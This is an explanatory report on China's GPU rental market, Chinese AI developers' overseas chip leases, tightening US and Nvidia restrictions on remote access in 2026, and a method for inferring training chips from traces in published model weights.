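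The American rule of November 2026 may reverse that effect. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that mainland clusters built with smuggled Nvidia chips fall far short of training demand. Developers who lose their overseas leases may have to rent Chinese chips at home, including in state-funded centres, and those whose training software already runs on Ascends will be able to switch soonest.

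## Why did GPU rental prices in China collapse, and what followed?

A developer in China without its own cluster or an agreement with a large cloud can rent from smaller companies on the open market. These companies offer servers full of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. By early 2025 they had more servers than customers. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that a server with eight H100s rented for 75,000 yuan a month, down from a peak of about 180,000. By late 2026, some customers offering 100,000 yuan could not find one to rent.

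### Who bought the chips, and on what terms did they rent them out?

The building boom began in spring 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4. Companies announced more than 500 data-centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, according to Sixth Tone's *Can China’s Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*. Huawei and China Mobile took part, some local governments put in money, and speculators followed.

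High rents made this look like a safe investment. Before running costs, a server that cost 2.5 million yuan would pay for itself in 14 months at a rent of 180,000 yuan a month, but would take nearly three years at 75,000.

Companies from other industries kept entering the market even after rental prices fell. In a filing on CNINFO (2026), a disclosure site for Chinese listed companies, a textile manufacturer says it plans to buy a company with computing centres in Zixing and Haikou. It admits it has no experienced staff or technical background in the field. In mid-2025 it had 115 million yuan in cash, enough to buy about 34 H100 servers at September 2026 prices.

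Owners usually rent out whole servers by the month. Under the standard terms defined by Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), a price-reporting company that also tracks computing, the rent covers the chips' electricity and a basic internet connection but not maintenance or software.

The Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published one such contract from autumn 2025. A Beijing company rented it four H200 servers for a month at 74,900 yuan each, and an A800 server at 25,500 yuan a month. Nvidia could not legally sell H200s to China at the time, and the contract doesn't show how the company got them. The contract allows the institute to resell the computing time, so a provider on these terms may not know who is using its chips.

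The provider promised that each server would work 99.5 per cent of the time. That is fine for a customer with four servers, but DeepSeek-V3's cluster had 256. If each were down 0.5 per cent of the time, an average of about 1.3 servers would be down at any moment. A training run that size needs spare servers and recovery software like ByteDance's, which a contract for individual servers doesn't provide.

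### How far did rents fall?

A monthly rent of 180,000 yuan for eight chips works out to about $4.30 per chip-hour, and 75,000 yuan to about $1.80, assuming 720 hours a month. The lower rate is slightly less than the $2 DeepSeek assumed when it calculated the cost of its V3 run.

Rents fell in the United States too. Eugene Cheah wrote in the newsletter Latent Space in October 2024 that H100s had cost $8 an hour a year earlier and several marketplaces were offering them for less than $2. So causes specific to China can't explain the whole fall in Chinese prices.

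GPU rents in China were already low by then. In September 2024 the Financial Times found four small Chinese providers charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, or $0.75 per chip, according to TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024). Similar servers cost about $10 an hour in the United States, or $1.25 per chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China*. The Financial Times took the easy availability of these chips as a sign of widespread smuggling.

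A year later the gap had largely closed. The Shenzhen institute paid about $1.80 per chip-hour for its H200s. Outside China, one-year contracts for the H100, which has less memory, reached a low of $1.70 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

### Which explanations hold up?

Overbuilding is the best-supported cause. AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation by Caiwei Chen, who interviewed contractors, project managers and an executive at a server company. It cites Chinese news outlets that reported up to 80 per cent of newly built computing resources were unused. That figure is an upper bound with no published method, and it doesn't cover older data centres. But China's planning agency had aimed to bring at least 60 per cent of the country's data centres into use by the end of the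 year, so officials evidently saw a problem too.

Much of the idle capacity was probably in centres with weaker chips, poor connections between servers, or no chips at all, rather than in working H100s. Electricity for an H100 server costs roughly 2,700 to 6,500 yuan a month, depending on the region, so an owner would do better to cut the rent well below 75,000 yuan than to switch the server off.

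Fewer companies were also training their own models. A Sixth Tone commentary cites an Economic Observer report that only 10 per cent of the 144 companies that registered models with China's internet regulator in 2024 were still investing in large-scale training. That would leave about 14 potential customers for big clusters. The commentary says DeepSeek's R1 model led other companies to adapt an existing model instead of training one. R1 may have prolonged the slump, but it can't have started it, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and KrASIA's *Nvidia GPU rentals drop sharply, but experts say no cause for panic* had already reported the fall in rents in October 2024.

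KrASIA's sources also attributed falling prices to AI companies waiting for Nvidia's GB200, which is cheaper to run, instead of renting older chips. This explains the fall in American prices better than the fall in Chinese prices, since Nvidia could not sell the GB200 to China. Some Chinese developers could still wait to rent it abroad.

Remote locations are a weaker explanation. The 20-millisecond delay to Inner Mongolia hardly affects training, and it is small even for inference, where a model takes seconds to write a long answer. In September 2026 an H100 server rented for an average of 81,000 yuan in western China and 82,500 around Shanghai, according to SMM's *H100 Western Average Price Rises, A100 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Adjusted Upward*. Customers may have cared more about location in 2025, when they had more choice. Huawei's 910B is easier to find than the H100, and its rent was 30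 per cent lower in the west than in Beijing.

The shift to inference first hurt these owners, because companies that only serve finished models have little use for a big training cluster. But as more people used Chinese models, those companies needed far more chips, which helped the owners. Morgan Stanley reported that MiniMax, Zhipu and Qwen were each processing up to six or seven times as many tokens in February and March 2026 as in December, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*.

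### Idle servers and scarce clusters

Chips scattered over many small centres can't easily pre-train one model together, so China could have idle servers and still be short of training clusters.

Rental prices also depend on the type of chip. In July 2026 customers were competing for H100 servers at 75,000 to 80,000 yuan a month. That month, SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* described a buyer's market for servers with Huawei's 910B2 chips, which rented for 13,500 yuan a month. The 910B series has roughly the same peak speed as the A100, but A100 servers rented for more than twice as much, presumably because customers were paying for Nvidia's software.

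Some operators now lease chips from small data centres and rent them out as one pool, according to SMM's *NVIDIA GPU 부족으로 전대 물결 촉발, 분산 자원 통합이 주류로 부상* (2026). The pooled chips help with inference but don't form a training cluster.

Large cloud providers also rent from this market. SMM's *H20 Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei Lower Bound Loosens, Inference Resources Expand via Direct Contracts* reports that a leading one was adding inference capacity in October 2026. The cloud provider asked suppliers for a customs declaration and proof that they owned the servers, and insisted on signing directly with the owner. These checks cover where the hardware came from but don't address who will use it.

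### Rents in 2026

Rents for older Nvidia chips rose modestly in 2026, while H200 rents may have nearly doubled. The figures below are monthly rents in yuan for an eight-chip server.

| Chip | Earlier rent | Rent in September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | about 31,000 (September 2024) | 37,500 to 39,000 |
| A800 | 25,500 (autumn 2025) | 32,000 |
| H100 | 75,000 (reported in March 2025) | 82,500 |
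| H200 | 74,900 (autumn 2025) | 132,000 to 134,000 |

The H200 comparison depends on the version, because the higher 2026 rents are for servers with NVLink. Servers with slot-mounted H200s rented for 98,000 yuan, according to SMM's *Indexes Edge Up for Two Cards; H200 Rental at 98,000*. The Shenzhen contract doesn't specify a version, so the true rise could be as little as 31 per cent.

Customers were also willing to pay for faster links between older chips. Rent for the H800, whose links were slowed, was falling while rent for the H100 rose. SMM's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000* lists an H800 server at 69,000 yuan on a one-year lease, about a fifth less than an H100 server. The same bulletin describes a customer who offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month H100 rental and found no supplier.

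Most of these figures are asking prices or bids. In Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026), SMM's chief computing analyst, Liu Xiaolei, says actual transaction prices are opaque.

H100s were still cheaper to rent in China than elsewhere. The September average of 82,500 yuan is about $2.10 per chip-hour, including tax. An index of rental transactions outside the big American clouds was $2.74 in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

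The B300 was harder to find. It rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on one-year contracts in April 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, reports that B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent in the weeks after the American rule of mid-November. A Shenzhen reseller said his channels had long had no B300s to rent or sell. But outside China, the rent fell from $7.72 to $7.19 per chip-hour between late October and late November, as data centres in Asia that had expected Chinese customers looked for American ones, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*.

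### Buying a server

Purchase prices rose much faster than rents. An eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in China at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to 6 million yuan, or nearly $900,000, for the NVLink version. Sellers in Hong Kong wanted $720,000 to $750,000 for H200 servers but would not let buyers take them to the mainland. If the Hong Kong servers were the same version, getting one across the border added about a fifth to its price.

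The price of a B300 server rose even more, from about 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April 2026 and 22 million (about $3 million) by early December. Similar servers cost $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. Reuters' sources linked the rise through April partly to a crackdown on smuggling, after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March.

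At these prices, buying a server to rent it out looks like a poor investment. A 6-million-yuan H200 server rented out at 134,000 yuan a month would take 45 months to earn back its price, compared with about 28 months for a server bought and rented out a year earlier. Buyers may expect rents to rise further, or they may need the chips for their own work and doubt they can keep renting them. Companies that bought servers before prices rose can still make money at current rents.

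Reuters' sources also said that many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware because they fear American sanctions. That leaves room for little-known intermediaries, such as the drone distributor that allegedly rented B300 servers to Moonshot.

### Could a frontier developer have rented its cluster here?

During the slump, a frontier developer could have afforded to rent enough servers for a training run. At 75,000 yuan a month each, 256 H100 servers would have cost about $2.7 million a month, or $5.3 million for a two-month run like V3's. It is less clear whether any one company on the open market had 256 suitable servers on the same fast network. Moonshot most likely trained Kimi K2 on rented H800s around that time, so at least one Chinese company probably had a large cluster to rent out. But Moonshot may have rented the cluster through Alibaba, its shareholder, rather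 than on the open market.

By July 2026, even 128 H100 servers, or 1,024 chips, were hard to find in one place. Two buyers were each looking for that many, and a computing provider said no single supplier could deliver them as a cluster, according to SMM's *Two buyers each seek 128 H100 units; suppliers question authenticity* (2026). One buyer was negotiating with a supplier in Inner Mongolia that had 64 servers. SMM doubted the orders were genuine, partly because 128 servers are far more than a company needs to run DeepSeek's V4-Pro. But 128 servers would be a small cluster for training. At the speed DeepSeek reached on V3, 1,024 chips would take about three and a half months to pre-train V3 and nearly 11 months to pre-train V4-Pro.

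In September a supplier near Shanghai offered 128 H100 servers together, but only on a five-year lease at 84,000 yuan per server a month, or about 5 million yuan per server over the full term. Buying a server cost 3.2 to 3.4 million yuan, plus electricity and space. Leasing all 128 would cost about $96 million. A developer that wanted the machines for one training run would have to find other uses or tenants for them for most of the five years.

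Someone was also offering 158 servers with Huawei's 910C chips for rent that month, at 66,000 yuan each. The total rent would be about the same as for the 128 H100 servers, and the cluster would do roughly as much training work if each server has eight chips and a developer could match the utilisation that engineers in Shenzhen reached when post-training V4-Pro.

Alibaba's reported agreement with Moonshot covers about 20,000 chips, nearly 20 times as many as in the 128-server cluster near Shanghai. Suppliers may negotiate other deals of that size privately, so they could be missing from SMM's bulletins. A developer relying on publicly offered servers in 2026 could have rented enough for post-training or for training a model of V3's size, but would have struggled to train a flagship as large as V4-Pro quickly enough to compete.

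## How much do Chinese developers rent abroad?

The main evidence that Chinese developers train frontier models abroad is still a November 2025 Financial Times report, which The Irish Times also published. Two unnamed sources told the Financial Times that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies typically lease data centres from non-Chinese owners.

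The sources dated the steady rise in offshore training from April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20. The restriction can't fully explain the rise, because the H20 is better suited to inference and losing it only slightly reduced developers' pre-training capacity. ByteDance had also begun leasing H100s in Malaysia in February. The restriction may have convinced developers that they could not rely on any lawful supply of Nvidia chips at home. Leasing also became safer that year, because President Trump scrapped a Biden-era rule that would have limited it. A data-centre operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that the region was "an obvious choice" for companies that needed the best chips and wanted to stay within the law.

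China's ban on moving private data out of the country does little to stop developers from pre-training abroad, since most pre-training text comes from public sources. Developers increasingly use Chinese chips for inference, but they also serve foreign customers from data centers in Southeast Asia, so the computing power they lease there is not always for training.

DeepSeek was an exception and trained in China, according to people cited in the same report.

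### The known and alleged arrangements

The table below lists leases, reported plans and one official allegation. Evidence is "strong" if it comes from a company's own documents, "moderate" if it comes from unnamed people who described an agreement, and "weak" if it concerns only talks or an accusation without published proof.

| Developer | Country | Chips | Owner and operator | Purpose | Evidence |
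|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Southeast Asia | Unknown | Non-Chinese companies | Training | Moderate |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 Blackwells, planned | Aolani, founded in Singapore | Research and serving customers abroad | Moderate |
| ByteDance | Norway | 2,304 B200s | Nscale, British | Unclear | Strong |
| ByteDance | Indonesia | More than 7,000 B200s, under consideration | Unknown | Unclear | Weak |
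| Tencent | Japan and Australia | 15,000 B200s | Datasection, Japanese | Unclear | Moderate |
| Tencent | Southeast Asia | About 100,000 of unknown type, reportedly cancelled | Oracle, American | Unclear | Moderate |
| Tencent | Indonesia | About 6,000 GB300s, due in early 2027 | Nscale, British | Unclear | Moderate |
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwells | An Indonesian data centre | Training for finance and science | Moderate |
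| Moonshot | Thailand | Unknown number of GB300s | Unknown | "Likely" training | Weak |
| Moonshot | Europe | 8,000 or more Blackwells, talks only | Unnamed cloud companies | Mainly inference | Weak |

Alibaba's entry is the least informative, although it may be one of the largest renters. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were the biggest clients of data centres in Southeast Asia, but no public source says how many chips Alibaba leases there or from whom. An Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to the cloud operator Megaspeed, according to Singapore filings reviewed by Reuters and cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*. This financing doesn't show that Alibaba used Megaspeed's chips.

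In November 2026, Eddie Wu warned that Alibaba might lower its data-centre target. This suggests that Alibaba leases a lot of computing capacity, but doesn't show how much of it Qwen uses.

### ByteDance in Malaysia and Norway

ByteDance's largest known overseas project is a cluster that Aolani Cloud plans to own and run in Malaysia. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, Aolani will install about 500 racks of 72 Blackwell chips each, or about 36,000 chips in total. The hardware is worth around $2.5 billion. If each Blackwell does a little over twice the work of an H800, the cluster could pre-train a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro in less than a week.

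The project is far larger than anything Aolani had run before. The company told the Journal it was operating about $100 million worth of hardware. It is unclear who is paying for the new cluster, but a long lease with ByteDance might persuade banks to lend the money. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports that investors including a Singapore venture-capital firm set up Aolani in late 2023 under a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Aolani said its customers don't own the chips or have any claim to them, which would make the cluster leased capacity even if ByteDance's rent pays for nearly all of it.

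The Decoder reports that ByteDance plans to use the chips for AI research outside China and to meet demand from customers abroad. Both uses are plausible, since ByteDance has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle and earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China. The cluster could also train Seed's flagship models, but that isn't part of the stated plan.

It is also unclear how much of the cluster is running. In September 2026 Aolani (2026) announced another computing agreement with Nvidia. Aolani expects to have two sites in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, and the agreement brings its total capacity to more than 100 megawatts, according to 界面's *Aolani与英伟达合作，在东南亚扩建AI算力中心基础设施* (2026). At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, ByteDance's 36,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. The chips could be housed at the new sites or in a separate building.

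The evidence for ByteDance's lease in Norway is better because it comes from Nscale, the British company that rents out the chips. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nscale's filing for a share sale in the United States shows a contract for 2,304 B200s with Spring (SG), a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring accounted for 73 per cent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but the filing doesn't mention ByteDance.

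That cluster is small compared with the one planned for Malaysia, but at the speed assumed above, its 2,304 B200s could pre-train DeepSeek-V3 in about three weeks and V4-Pro in about nine. The chips could just as well be serving TikTok's users in Europe.

ByteDance also uses an Nscale site in Iceland, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, a December 2026 article based on another Financial Times report. Nscale's agreements with Chinese customers cover at least 30 megawatts and are worth about $3 billion. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 30 megawatts would power about 15,000 chips, nearly twice as many as the 8,300 reported for ByteDance in Norway and Tencent in Indonesia. The rest may be in Iceland, or the 30 megawatts may include parts of the Indonesian site that Tencent isn't renting.

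### Tencent's three contracts

A public document gives some support to reports of Tencent's deal in Japan and Australia. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Tencent was renting Blackwell chips from Datasection, a Japanese data-centre operator, for more than $1.2 billion. Datasection had disclosed a three-year B200 contract with an unnamed customer at $3.09 per chip-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*. At that rate, 15,000 chips would cost $1.22 billion over three years. The similar totals make the Financial Times's account more credible, though they don't prove that the customer was Tencent.

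The largest reported lease was Tencent's with the American company Oracle. The Financial Times reported on 30 September 2026 that Tencent had agreed earlier that year to rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips in several Oracle data centres in Southeast Asia for five years. The contract was worth about $7 billion, with about 30 per cent (roughly $2.1 billion) due upfront, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company commented.

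Judging by the price, the chips were more likely Hoppers than B200s, as Tom's Hardware also suggests, unless the estimate of the contract's value is too low. Seven billion dollars over five years is about $1.60 per chip-hour, roughly half of Datasection's rate for a B200. Tom's Hardware estimates that servers for 100,000 B200s would cost $5.44 billion. At 2 kilowatts per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $700 million over the five years. Oracle would have had less than $900 million left for buildings, networks, staff and interest, which looks far too little.

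On 4 November the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after American officials approached it with concerns. Senior officials in Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had separately visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips, according to Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure*. Oracle, Tencent and the White House did not comment. The Financial Times relied on unnamed sources for both the deal and its cancellation, so its second report does not independently confirm the first.

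If the account is right, Washington stopped the largest known lease before it had a rule against such contracts. Oracle is an American company that sells to the federal government and needs export licences, so it couldn't easily ignore a request from the White House. A company in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta would have less to lose by refusing, though it would still want Nvidia to keep supplying it.

Tencent still has its contract with Nscale for about 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia. They will use nearly half of the site's initial 24 megawatts, according to Boursorama's *Nscale sous surveillance pour ses contrats avec Tencent et ByteDance*. The site isn't due to open until early 2027, so Tencent can't have trained any existing model there.

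### Did Moonshot train in Thailand?

On 22 July 2026, a few days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips. He wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

The words "acquired" and "used" matter because American law treated buying and renting differently in July 2026. If Moonshot bought GB300 servers and the supplier had no US licence, someone probably broke the law. If it only rented time on another company's chips in Thailand, the arrangement may have been legal. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios treated the conduct as a breach of export rules. But the sentence about chips doesn't show whether the acquired servers were the ones in Thailand, and it doesn't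 name a data centre or give the number of chips.

Kratsios was less certain about training, which he called only "likely". A government can learn from shipping records or informants that a company has access to certain machines without knowing what runs on them.

Moonshot did not respond to Reuters. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington called Kratsios's comments "entirely unfounded" and said China respects intellectual property, according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. The spokesperson seems to have been responding mainly to the accusation about American models. They rejected the claim about chips only in general terms and did not say where Moonshot trained K3.

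The signs of GB200 or GB300 chips in K3's published weights fit Kratsios's description of the hardware. The same analysis estimated that the final run needed only 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwells, which would be a fairly small cluster. But Moonshot could have used those chips in Thailand, elsewhere abroad or in China.

On the day of the accusation, before anyone had published evidence for it, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was considering sanctions and adding Moonshot to a trade blacklist. Any cloud company thinking of renting chips to Moonshot now had to consider that the US government might soon forbid it.

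Moonshot kept looking for capacity. Four unnamed people told CNBC that it had discussed renting Blackwell chips in Europe from neoclouds, companies that specialise in buying Nvidia chips and renting them out. According to the Latin American news site Infobae, which gives the fullest account of what each source said, three of the four said Moonshot was looking for Blackwells, and one mentioned clusters of 8,000 chips or more. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted the chips to serve users, and a third also knew of interest in clusters for training. None knew of a completed deal.

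The talks are therefore weak evidence about training, but a cluster of 8,000 Blackwells would be big enough for it. The estimate from K3's weights implies that 8,000 chips could have finished that model's final training run in roughly two to five weeks. A tenant with a multi-year lease could serve users for most of that time and switch some or all of the chips to training for a month, if the network between them was fast enough. The landlord can't tell from the size of an order how the tenant plans to use the chips.

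Moonshot's abandoned lease in Indonesia was much smaller. At Datasection's rate, $150 million would pay for about 1,850 B200s for three years.

### How many of the operators are Western?

The total depends on whether one counts the cancelled Oracle contract. The other leases with known chip counts add up to about 61,600 Blackwells. That figure excludes the talks, the cluster ByteDance is considering in Indonesia, and the unknown number of chips in Thailand.

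| Operators | Chips without Oracle's contract | Share | Share with Oracle's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0 | 0% | 62% |
| British | 8,304 | 13% | 5% |
| Japanese | 15,000 | 24% | 9% |
| Singaporean or Indonesian | 38,300 | 62% | 24% |

American and British companies run about an eighth of the counted chips, or about two-thirds if the Oracle contract is included. This estimate of Western control depends too much on a single contract, but there are few others to count. It also counts all chips equally, although Oracle's were probably slower than Blackwells.

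American companies may run some of this capacity, although the table shows zero. Oracle is one of ByteDance's main data-centre providers in Asia, according to Sözcü's *100 bin yapay zeka çipine erişim planına ABD engeli*, a Turkish article based on Financial Times reporting. The article gives no chip count, and ByteDance also needs ordinary servers for TikTok, so we can't tell whether Oracle supplies chips for training.

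Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States, which was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026. He thinks this probably happens, but finds much less information about it than about renting in Southeast Asia. He suggests that Chinese companies prefer other countries because the American government can collect intelligence more easily on American soil.

The site and its operator may answer to different governments. Tencent's GB300s will be in Indonesia, but their operator, Nscale, has its headquarters in London, so British authorities could give it orders about the contract. Aolani's cluster falls mainly under the authority of Malaysia and Singapore. The US government can pressure both companies by threatening to stop future deliveries of Nvidia chips, though this works less well on an operator that already has all the chips it needs.

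### Why rent chips for training?

Developers rent abroad mostly because they can't buy Blackwell chips for use in China. Insiders told the Wall Street Journal that using rented Blackwells had been expensive and awkward, according to an early 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*. Still, companies were already discussing renting Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, in Southeast Asia and the Middle East.

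Tom's Hardware argues that developers who rent computing power may have to share machines, wait in queues and accept the operator's set-up, which would limit the size of their training runs. These are real drawbacks of an ordinary cloud service, but they apply less to a company that leases a whole cluster for years. Aolani's planned cluster would have been built around ByteDance's needs, and ByteDance could have reserved it for one job.

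Distance matters little for pre-training, whether the cluster is in Inner Mongolia or abroad, and weights trained abroad are easy to send to China. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in less than 15 minutes. The developer can then run the model in China on whatever chips it has.

Even a short overseas lease is valuable, because a developer needs the foreign cluster for only a few months to produce a flagship model and keeps the model if it later loses access. The developer would then have to find another cluster for its next model.

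### Can anyone estimate the total?

If the reports are right, the 61,600 Blackwells are a rough minimum for what Chinese companies have agreed to rent. Together they would provide about 139 exaFLOPS of 16-bit computing power, about 5 per cent of the official figure for all AI computing capacity in mainland China in September 2026. If Tencent's 100,000 cancelled chips were Hoppers, they would have added 99 exaFLOPS.

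Not all of those 61,600 chips are running. Tencent's 6,000 in Indonesia are not due until 2027, and some or all of ByteDance's 36,000 in Malaysia may not be running either. The other leases cover fewer than 20,000 chips.

The list of leases also has large gaps. It omits Alibaba, the H100s that ByteDance has leased in Malaysia since 2025, ByteDance's capacity in Iceland, and MiniMax, which rents a good deal of capacity abroad. Journalists tend to learn of very large or controversial deals, so they have probably missed many smaller ones. Since the two reportedly biggest tenants account for most of these gaps, the true total could be several times the minimum.

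The region's total data centre capacity is a poor guide to how much Chinese developers rent, because nobody has published their share of it. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the Asia-Pacific region outside China will have about 15 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026, compared with more than 24 gigawatts in China. These figures cover all customers and all kinds of computing. If Chinese AI companies used 1 per cent of the 15 gigawatts, they could power about 75,000 Blackwells, and at 10 per cent they could power about 750,000. Tan expects Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years to take up much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia, but he gives no percentage.

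A reasonable guess is that Chinese companies have agreed to rent between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand advanced chips abroad. The share used for training is even less certain. The Financial Times' two sources described training by Alibaba and ByteDance but didn't give chip-hours, and INF Tech trains specialised systems rather than frontier models. The purpose of the other leases is mixed, alleged or unclear. There is public evidence that some frontier training takes place on rented foreign clusters, but not enough to estimate a percentage.

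### How did access tighten in 2026?

Nvidia began restricting rentals before the American government did. According to the Financial Times, by early November 2026 Nvidia had told cloud partners worldwide that at least 51 per cent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia gave the instruction verbally, through sales staff and regional teams, and applied it only to new deals. When asked about the reports, an Nvidia spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, and said only that the United States could not win the AI race if the world's infrastructure relied on foreign chips.

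Under such a limit, a provider that rents 10,000 chips to Chinese companies must rent at least 10,400 to other customers. Those customers are hard to find in places where Chinese companies have been the main source of demand. One group in Singapore told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US".

The limit's effect depends on what Nvidia counts. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* describes the limit as a share of the provider's capacity, while other accounts refer to its services. ByteDance's planned chips would take up about 70 per cent of Aolani's announced 100 megawatts. If Nvidia counts capacity, the lease could continue because it is an existing deal, but Aolani might have to find non-Chinese tenants before it could offer ByteDance more. If Nvidia counts revenue, Nscale would have been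 well over the limit in 2025, when ByteDance provided 73 per cent of its revenue. Nscale has since signed large contracts with Anthropic and Microsoft, which should reduce that share.

Nvidia also cut its list of approved buyers in Asia by more than half. In Southeast Asia, it now requires companies that want to become official cloud partners to use its Fleet Intelligence tracking system. The shorter list may have partly worked against Washington's aims, because Chinese groups that could no longer get chips through the removed buyers turned to leasing instead.

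Chinese customers also have to pay more in advance. One of CNBC's sources said that, in the European talks, Moonshot was asked to pay 30 to 50 per cent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would. At Datasection's rate, renting 8,000 B200s for three years would cost $650 million. If a neocloud normally asked for 20 per cent upfront, a non-Chinese customer would pay $130 million and Moonshot would pay $169 million to $195 million.

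Neoclouds ask for a larger deposit because they usually borrow to buy the chips. If the US government bans the lease after a year, the neocloud still has to repay its lenders while it looks for another tenant, and the deposit covers some of that risk. Larger deposits also favour groups like ByteDance and Tencent, which can find a few hundred million dollars more easily than a start-up.

In the second week of November, some Chinese companies tried to reserve foreign capacity before the rules changed. Three unnamed people told Reuters that a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity, that other companies had contacted data-centre operators, and that smaller laboratories were considering it. The companies feared that a scandal involving Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, would help the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to regulate such rentals, pass the US Senate.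 The Business Times carried the report without naming the companies or giving the amount of capacity they wanted.

They had very little time, because the US government published its own rule on 16 November without waiting for the bill, and the rule took effect three days later. Its licence threshold equals the computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Every lease in the table with a known chip count exceeds that. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and their applications may give the US government a much better count of these leases than the public has.

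## What do published model weights show about chips and the size of runs?

On 12 November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the non-profit group Unemployment Labs, published an analysis of Chinese models based only on their publicly downloadable weights. He found numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six models that four developers had released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same developers match Nvidia's older Hopper chips. He also estimated how many chips the newer models' training runs needed.

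### How a chip leaves a trace

Before training begins, software gives every weight a starting value that looks random. An algorithm calculates these values from a single number, the seed, so running it again with the same seed and settings produces exactly the same values. PyTorch, the most widely used software for this work, uses an algorithm called Philox.

The chip divides the job among many thousands of threads, which run in parallel and each have their own sequence of numbers. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) repeats DePue's example of a row of boxes. If 48 threads share the row, the first thread puts its first three numbers in boxes 1, 49 and 97. If 40 threads share it, the same three numbers go in boxes 1, 41 and 81. The two arrangements match only in the first 40 boxes.

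The number of workers depends on the chip. For a large block of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's streaming multiprocessors, or cores:

| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, H800 | 132 | 270,336 |
| B200, B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| GB200, GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

If an H800 and a B300 used the same seed to generate starting values for a block of 500 million weights, only the first 270,336 values, about 0.05 per cent, would match. Anyone who can recover enough starting values can therefore tell these three groups of chips apart, but can't tell an H800 from an H200.

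Training overwrites most of a model's random starting values. But the vocabulary usually includes reserved tokens that never appear in the training text, and training may leave their rows of weights unchanged. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. *SeedPrints*, a paper on tracing models' ancestry, also relies on lasting effects of the random start, but its method compares models' predictions and doesn't identify chips.

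### Six trillion guesses

DePue didn't know the seed or the layout for any of these models, so he searched about 6 trillion combinations for the ones that best reproduced the surviving traces. He then tested the best combinations on weights he had kept out of the search.

With that many attempts, some wrong combination will fit fairly well by luck. If chance scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 6 trillion should be a little over 7 standard deviations above the average, and DePue allows for about 8. His strongest results for the six models range from 49 to 1,385. These scores are too high to be luck, but they could still come from a mistake in the method.

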